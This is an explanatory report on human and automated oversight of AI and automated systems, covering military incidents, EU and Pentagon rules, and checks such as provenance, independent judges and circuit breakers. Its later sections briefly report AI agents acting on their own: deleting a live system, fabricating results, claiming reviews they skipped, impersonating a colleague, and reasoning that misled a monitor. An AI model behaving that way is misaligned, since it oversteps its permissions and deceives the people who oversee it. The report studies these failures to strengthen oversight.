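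A more accurate machine can still be worth having, because fewer errors can get through in total even if the reviewer misses a larger share of them. If similar rates applied to review, undetected errors would make up 1.6% of the output of a machine that was wrong 10% of the time, and 0.3% of the output of one that was wrong 1% of the time. The danger is that an organisation will assume the reviewer's 84% success rate with the old machine will hold for the new one.

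Experience with AI agents may also weaken review. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts on security, AI deployment and investigation. They conclude that as agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Interviews can identify such a problem but can't measure how common it is.

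Usage data are more mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it, which may be a sensible use of their attention. The data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

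People may also lose the skills that review requires. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed. But Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar in a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill needed to review AI-written code.

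### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members mistook it for an F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending towards the ship. The airliner had taken off only seven minutes before the missile launch, and the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

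The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". On this account, the crew made an error of orientation: they expected an attack and interpreted the readings to fit. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, though his ship was not in the gun battle.

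Fisher and Kingma (2001), in *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters*, point to another possible cause. The airliner's track number had changed during the flight, and the system had reused the old number for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received correct data about the wrong plane. If this happened, a calmer crew might have made the same mistake, and the remedy would have been to assign track numbers differently.

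On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The Patriot system made the first error when it classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether a missile was coming at them.

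The soldiers had little basis for disagreeing, though more willingness to disagree might have helped. The inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising threats in general and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. The battery also had poor contact with headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned in training to trust the software.

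On 2 April, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers made ready in case of an attack. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. The commander had meant to decide later whether to fire and still had the formal authority to refuse, but the order to ready the launchers, which seemed only preparatory, had been the last chance to use that authority.

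The Vincennes crew would have done better to believe their system, and the Patriot crews to doubt theirs, so a general instruction to trust software more, or to trust it less, would have helped in one case and hurt in the other. None of the crews had a quick, independent way to check whether their system was right.

AI agents can also take an irreversible step during a task that looks routine. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 in which a coding agent assigned to fix a bug deleted and rebuilt the live system, and the service was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions. Review may also have failed, because an engineer who would have rejected the deletion can't do so if the agent already has permission to carry it out.

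### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes many systems for policing, hiring, courts and medicine. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

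Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to Lavender or a Patriot battery even in Europe.

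Article 14 is strongest on the reviewer's authority to intervene and weakest on the time and evidence needed to decide when to do so. It sets no minimum time per case, and a police officer could have a working stop button but see nothing that would justify pressing it. Requiring reviewers to be aware of bias is also a modest requirement, since doctors with 20 hours of training still followed wrong advice.

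A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each misses 40% of false matches and their errors are independent, 16% get past both. But if both compare the same blurred photograph with the same database picture, they will often make the same mistake, and the figure could be close to 40%. The law lets the EU or its member states exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule where they consider it disproportionate, and these are the authorities most likely to use such systems.

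### What the Pentagon requires

The US counterpart for weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the first version, from 2012, on 25 January 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a letter to Congress, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the phrase has no definition and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote.

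The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe it does. In 2021, a colonel who worked on defences against drones said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the colonel was "simply wrong". The misunderstanding persisted in 2026, when a defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

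The directive's definition of autonomous weapons is hard to reconcile with that statement. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes it as covering weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Pentagon can build and use such weapons if they pass the required reviews. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons differ in who selects the target. A missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by an officer is semi-autonomous, while one that searches an area and picks a ship is autonomous. Human judgment can therefore mean deciding where and when to release a weapon, hours before it finds anything to attack.

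New autonomous weapons normally need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the forces receive them. The Pentagon can waive both in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version of the policy added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews to particular weapons, so outsiders can hardly judge how well they work.

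| What the reviewer needs | EU AI Act | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing evidence | Output that people can interpret, and ways to notice anomalies | A clear interface that shows the weapon's status |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum |
| Willingness to disagree | Awareness of automation bias | Training in the weapon's abilities and limits |
| Authority | Power to override the output | Clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off |
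| Action in time | A way to stop the system | If the weapon can't finish within its set time and area, it must stop or ask an operator |

The Pentagon's rules on human judgment are changing. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The directive containing it probably survived the memo. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the 2023 version as the latest, and on 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it, which would make little sense if it no longer applied. The order allowed 90 days, until early September, and requires a review every year after that.

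The directive's treatment of software like Maven is a larger gap than its wording on human judgment. The directive governs weapons, so software that recommends a target for a person to approve can fall outside it, even if the software does most of the interpretation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat any software that can select and engage targets by itself as an autonomous weapon, whether it runs in a missile or a command centre. The paper argues that the United States should adopt such systems faster, so the wider definition is not meant to slow adoption. But the test still depends on what the software can do without a person, so a system like Maven, with an officer who approves each target in 20 seconds, could stay outside even the wider definition.

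The House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the text doesn't explain what this judgment would look like, according to NOTUS. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country experiment and led the directive's 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that it would be useful for Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

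### Do oversight rules make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms by promising a safeguard that doesn't work. When something goes wrong, the caseworker or officer who approved the result then takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor.

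The second objection has some support in official statements. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. That is a reasonable legal principle, since software can't be prosecuted. But if an officer has 86 seconds per target and no access to the note that would reveal the error, punishing the officer will not prevent the next mistake.

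Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency adopted the algorithm. An agency could gather much of the evidence on oversight cheaply by mixing known errors into a test batch, as Qazi and colleagues did, and counting how many its staff find.

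One reply is that accuracy is only part of what human reviewers are for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that a reviewer may be there to explain a decision, treat the people affected with respect, or slow a process down. A benefits claimant may reasonably want to speak to a person even if the algorithm makes fewer mistakes. They agree with Green, though, that lawmakers often add a reviewer without deciding which of these jobs the reviewer should do, and someone who is good at one may be useless at another.

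Another reply is that organisations can change the conditions under which oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four requirements for effective oversight: the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over one's own conduct, and suitable intentions. In the Nairobi clinics, for example, the same staff using the same software responded to more alerts after coaching. Green's critique is therefore more convincing against rules that merely require a reviewer than against human review in general. The bail trial is also evidence against dropping reviewers simply because they are fallible, since the score alone would have done worse.

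Congress heard similar doubts on 16 September 2026, at a hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The warning about human approval that Oliverio reported came from this hearing. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that investigates human rights but can't pass laws. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the armed forces or the companies that supply the software, so the hearing was better evidence of critics' concerns than of how officers review targets.

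In its notice, the commission asked about "meaningful human control", a stronger phrase than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Senate's bill. Neither phrase specifies how much time a reviewer must have or which records the reviewer must be able to search. Under the Senate's wording, the Pentagon could argue that ten officers approving 1,000 targets a day were exercising appropriate judgment, even if they caught only 19% of the errors.

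## Checks built into the cycle

A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation has to find an error that may have entered much earlier. Designers can also check the stored facts, the system's picture of the situation, the action and its results. Every check misses some errors and takes time, costs money or raises false alarms, so the choice of checks depends on which errors are likely and how much harm they would do.

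### Checks on stored facts

*Provenance* is the record of where a stored fact came from, when someone last confirmed it and what depends on it. A database with provenance that lists a building as a barracks would also show the satellite image behind that label, the date of the image and the planned strikes that rely on the label. If an informant's report arrives through three channels, software can recognise that the copies share one origin and count the report once. Requiring a source for every stored claim also keeps out many claims that a language model has made up.

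A well-documented source can still be wrong, and provenance is easily lost when someone copies or summarises a record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an AI agent's memory keep each fact's source, date and uncertainty through every summary. This takes extra storage and some extra work whenever a fact moves.

An *expiry date* requires someone to confirm a fact again after a set time. The right interval depends on how quickly such facts change. If one building in twenty changes its use each year, a record has a 1% chance of being wrong after about ten weeks and 5% after a year. For a database of 10,000 buildings, keeping each record's chance of error below 5% takes 10,000 checks a year, and keeping it below 1% takes about 51,000. Rechecking a record only when an action is about to depend on it takes fewer checks. Either way, the person who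 renews the record has to look at new evidence. Analysts revalidated the school in Minab several times without correcting its label.

A *conflict alert* compares records about the same thing in different systems. If the target database lists a barracks and a business directory lists a school at the same address, the software alerts an analyst. This check can't find an error that all the records share, and it works only if the software can tell that two records describe the same building.

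Most alerts will be false if errors are rare, as with the program that looked for soldiers in a town of civilians. Suppose 1% of 10,000 records are wrong, and the software flags 90% of the wrong records (its *sensitivity*) and passes 95% of the correct ones (its *specificity*). It will flag 90 wrong records and 495 correct ones, so only 15% of its 585 alerts will be real.

Reviewing only the flagged records may still be worthwhile. At ten minutes per alarm, an analyst needs about 98 hours to go through all 585, or 65 minutes for each error found, whereas checking all 10,000 records would take 1,667 hours. But analysts who see mostly false alarms may begin to dismiss them unread. A second, independent check with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged records, would leave about 106 alarms, 77% of them real, but would also discard nine real ones.

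### Checks on the picture

The most direct check on a cycle's picture of the world is to look again before acting. A nurse repeats a blood test, an agent rereads the file it is about to overwrite, and a targeting team takes a new image of the building. This catches bad readings and recent changes, but not whatever the sensor can't detect, such as people inside a building. It also takes time, and the new observation can go out of date too. If one version of a program passes its tests and someone releases a later one, the approval doesn't cover the release. Tying each approval to an exact version keeps it from being applied to a later one.

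An *independent judge* is a person or model that did not do the work and reads evidence the worker did not use. The other evidence matters because a judge who reads only the worker's summary can find errors in logic, but not a fact that the summary leaves out.

### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues studied where such checks could have helped teams of AI agents. They collected records of 95 failed runs by six systems, 88 of them from Who&When, a public collection in which teams answer questions using tools such as a web browser. An instance of Anthropic's model Claude read each record in full and filled in a 38-field form. The form covered where the earliest fault behind the failure entered, how the error spread, whether anything in the record contradicted it, whether anyone noticed, and which checks could have reached it.

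In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, the most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as reporting a lookup the agent never did.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

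An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the team made a new plan that kept the false belief, then got stuck again in a slightly different way.

| Check | Runs it would have reached (of 95) | Runs in which it was the most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
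| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance on stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Fixed rules on permitted actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |

The judge applied to more runs than any other check because it would have read what the agents ignored. The *task contract* came second. It states the goal, the limits and the required evidence, and nobody may change it once the task has begun. Provenance was most often the most direct check, mainly because a rule against unsourced claims would have rejected fabrications immediately.

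Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

Wang and colleagues have not yet had people recheck a sample of Claude's readings of these records, but they did compare its answers with earlier human labels of the decisive mistake in each Who&When run. Claude placed the start of the trouble within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. It chose an earlier step than the human label in 37 of 88 runs and a later one in 11. An earlier choice can be correct, since a false assumption in the plan may precede the step that acts on it.

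The sample was also not random, it left out the longest records, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system, so it is weak evidence about irreversible actions. A separate scan of the raw records, which didn't rely on Claude's judgment, found failures that no check on the agents' beliefs would have prevented. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of Who&When, a content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

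The most serious limit is that the researchers studied only failures and did not rerun any of them with the checks in place. Successful runs may also contain evidence that seems to contradict a correct answer, and a judge that flagged all such evidence might interrupt many of them. Suppose 5% of runs are heading for failure, and a judge flags 74% of those but also 20% of the good runs. Only 16% of the runs it flags would be heading for failure. The table is therefore more useful for deciding where to check than for estimating how well the checks would work.

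### Using AI to check AI

Another AI model is the obvious choice for judge because it can read every item. The ten officers had time to check only 72% of their 1,000 targets and caught 19% of the errors. An AI checker that read all 1,000 and caught only 40% of the errors would find about twice as many.

But adding checks achieves little if they fail together. Three independent checks that each catch 80% of errors let through 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. If all three read the same bad record, they can miss the same errors and let through about 20%, which is no better than a single check. For two checks,

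chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed.

A second checker's average accuracy can be misleading, because the checker's value depends on how well it catches the errors the first one missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two language models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (zero if the errors are independent), then

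chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but making both models more accurate, so that each accepts 15%, reduces it to 6.8%.

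In the experiments, which covered 15 models, one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity gave a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With that method, mixing families lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Buying the second checker from a different company is therefore a weak safeguard by itself.

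The problem may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors also overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Checking with a different kind of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the fast model Jev. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

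Asking a model about both a claim and its opposite can expose some shared errors, even when the right answers are unknown. A model that agrees both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger must be wrong once. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. It can't detect an error when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

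Checkers that use different evidence seem to protect better than checkers that use different models. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Luca Zanolini of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. For a building like the school in Minab, one checker could read the military database and another could search public business listings. That would probably help more than having two different models read the same database, even if both checkers were copies of one model.

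The checker should also see the original records, because Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled a monitor that relied on it. Someone also has to confirm that the checker completed its review. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. AI checkers are worth using for their coverage, but a second approval based on the same evidence should add very little confidence.

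### Checks on the action

A *confidence threshold* lets an action go ahead only if the system is sure enough. How sure it should be depends on the stakes. If p is the probability that the picture is right, acting is worthwhile when p × benefit is greater than (1 − p) × harm, so

threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit).

If disconnecting an infected laptop saves 100 hours of repairs and disconnecting a healthy one wastes an hour, software should disconnect a laptop that has even a 1% chance of being infected. If a mistaken strike does 99 times as much harm as a justified one does good, a strike should require 99% certainty. A high threshold like this blocks some justified actions, and it gives little protection when a system assigns high confidence to wrong answers, as Gemma-4-31B often did.

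A *rate limit* caps the number or size of actions in a given time. It limits how many actions can go wrong before someone notices, but doesn't make any single action more likely to be right. Knight Capital's faulty program made about 19,000 trades per customer order. A cap of 1,000 per order would have stopped it after about 212,000 trades instead of more than four million. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $24 million instead of $460 million. The cap would have needed its own count of trades, because the program's count had failed. Rate limits also slow down legitimate work, and they don't prevent a single disastrous action.

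*Staging* holds back an action's outside effects until a further check has passed. For example, emails wait in an outbox, or a company sends new software to 1% of its customers before the rest. If someone finds a mistake during the wait, there is little or nothing to undo. But staging delays every action, including correct ones, and it is no use when an action has to happen immediately.

Once an action has left the system, even repeating it safely is difficult. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, the agent may pay again. In UndoBench, a test that Wang and colleagues describe, agents that simply retried after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The usual remedy is to give each request a unique key, so the receiving system ignores a second request with the same key. In another test, this reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. These keys are less dependable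 for language models than for ordinary programs, because a model may reword the request when it retries, and a key derived from the old wording may no longer match.

A *cautious default* is what a system does when the situation is uncertain or a reviewer doesn't answer. White recommends that weapons default to defensive action or no action. Doing nothing isn't always cautious, though. An insulin pump that stops when its sensor fails protects the patient from an overdose for an hour or two, but a whole day without insulin may make the patient dangerously ill.

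### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic stops, called *circuit breakers*, for decades. A pause gives traders time to find out whether prices fell because of real news or because programs were reacting to one another. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

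These halts took effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March, the index fell past the 7% mark one second after trading opened. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, because price swings subsided soon after trading resumed. But the exchanges wrote the report, with advice from large trading firms, so they were judging their own rules. The swings might also have subsided without the halts. On three of the four days, the index still closed more than 7% down.

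*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found a more mixed effect in the same month. Price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices grew just after the markets reopened, but traders also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped on balance.

Critics object that a halt can speed up the fall that triggers it. An investor who fears being unable to sell for 15 minutes has a reason to sell now, and that sale pushes the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of it and supporting evidence from market data. The data were E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market neared the threshold, prices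 swung more widely, further falls became more likely and trading increased.

Bad news could produce much of that pattern without any magnet effect, since it both lowers prices and makes traders nervous. WFE, the global trade association for exchanges, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020, the opposite of what a magnet effect would produce. The objection is therefore plausible but unproven for the United States.

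China's experience supports it more strongly. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that a market with larger normal swings needs a wider threshold.

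South Korea also has a milder stop aimed at software, called a *sidecar*. It suspends program trading for five minutes when futures on the main share index have been up or down at least 5% for at least a minute. Individual investors can keep trading. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 sidecars on the main market by late September, compared with 26 in 2008. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the market kept falling on 28 July despite a sidecar, until it was down 8% and the exchange halted all trading for 20 minutes. On 6 November, the exchange used a market-wide halt for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

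Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports complaints that investors rush to sell before the pause and that orders pile up during it. Others see the falls as an overdue correction after a long rise. If they are right, pausing program trading could hardly have prevented the falls. Halts probably work best against loops like the one in the Flash Crash, where a five-second pause ended the fall in futures. But a rule based only on the size of a price move can't distinguish such a loop from a fall caused by ordinary bad news.

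Other designs interrupt trading less or use a different trigger. When a major share's price moves sharply in Hong Kong, trading continues for five minutes within a fixed price range. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the magnet effect is weaker when the size of price swings, rather than the price level, triggers a halt.

### Whether the stop comes in time

A stop prevents harm only if

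detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until the action becomes irreversible.

In March 2020, the Chicago futures exchange CME learned of each US stock market halt on a conference call and stopped its own trading by hand, about a minute after the trigger. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, and CME let the trades stand. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had come in after the halts began, so the delay did less damage there.

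Suppose a company's AI agent pays invoices, and the bank can cancel a payment for up to 30 minutes. A monitor takes five minutes to notice a suspicious payment, an employee takes 15 to decide, and the bank takes two to cancel. The total of 22 minutes is within the limit. At night, the employee takes 45 minutes to answer, which brings the total to 52 minutes, too late to cancel. The company could hold night-time payments for an hour before sending them. It could also let the monitor cancel suspicious payments without asking, and have the employee resend the legitimate ones in the morning.

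A check that is fast enough on average can still be too slow in some cases. If the monitor usually needs five minutes but takes 20 for one bad payment in ten, the total for that payment is 37 minutes, and it gets through even during the day. Designers therefore have to add up the times for slow cases as well as typical ones.

### After the action

An *outcome check*, such as the nurse's second blood test, compares the result of an action with what the picture predicted. It comes too late to protect the first victim, so it mainly protects later ones.

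An *audit* is a review of many past actions. Auditors who examine only the items that raised alarms can't find the errors that the alarms missed, so they should also check a random sample of the rest. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the auditors can be about 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the unflagged items are wrong. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes about 3,000 error-free items. The auditors also need better evidence than the original reviewers had, or they will approve the same mistakes.

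When an audit finds a bad fact, someone has to withdraw everything that relied on it. Suppose a wrong label on one building has reached a target list, two summaries and an ally's database. If the provenance record lists these uses, software can mark all four as unconfirmed and redo only the work that depended on the label. It will miss unrecorded copies, including what people remember. Tracking dependencies takes effort from the start, and the affected work has to stop while someone checks it.

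Withdrawing a belief doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring its memory would have left the account renamed and the message sent. The company would need a separate log of changes made outside the agent's memory and a way to reverse each one, which is easy for an account name but impossible for a message that a colleague has already read.

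### Oversight as a second cycle

People still have to set the thresholds, answer the alarms and notice when a check has stopped working. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat this oversight as a second decision cycle around the first. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to step in, and intervene. Then they monitor the effect of what they did. The framework has at least three layers, which the authors illustrate with software that looks for bleeding in head scans:

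- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs. A radiologist corrects a wrong report before it affects the patient.
- *Systemic oversight* deals with patterns. Developers or safety officers study results from many patients and retrain the software or restrict its use.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer can require the hospital to have the model retrained.

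The layers can catch different errors. Suppose the software normally misses 5% of bleeds but misses 15% on scans from a new machine. A radiologist who sees two bleeds a month from that machine could work for a year without noticing a pattern. A safety officer reviewing 200 of them would find about 30 misses instead of the usual 10, but that would be too late for those 30 patients unless a radiologist had caught the individual mistakes.

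The second cycle can fail in the same ways as the first, and Gaube and colleagues' conditions for its success are largely the same as those for a single human reviewer. Information also has to pass between the layers, and the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab was never passed on.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. That is useful to know before an accident, but they did not measure whether the template reduces harm. They acknowledge that real-time human oversight may be impossible for systems of many interacting agents. In such systems, automatic checks would have to intervene quickly, while people would set the limits beforehand and revise them after studying the results.
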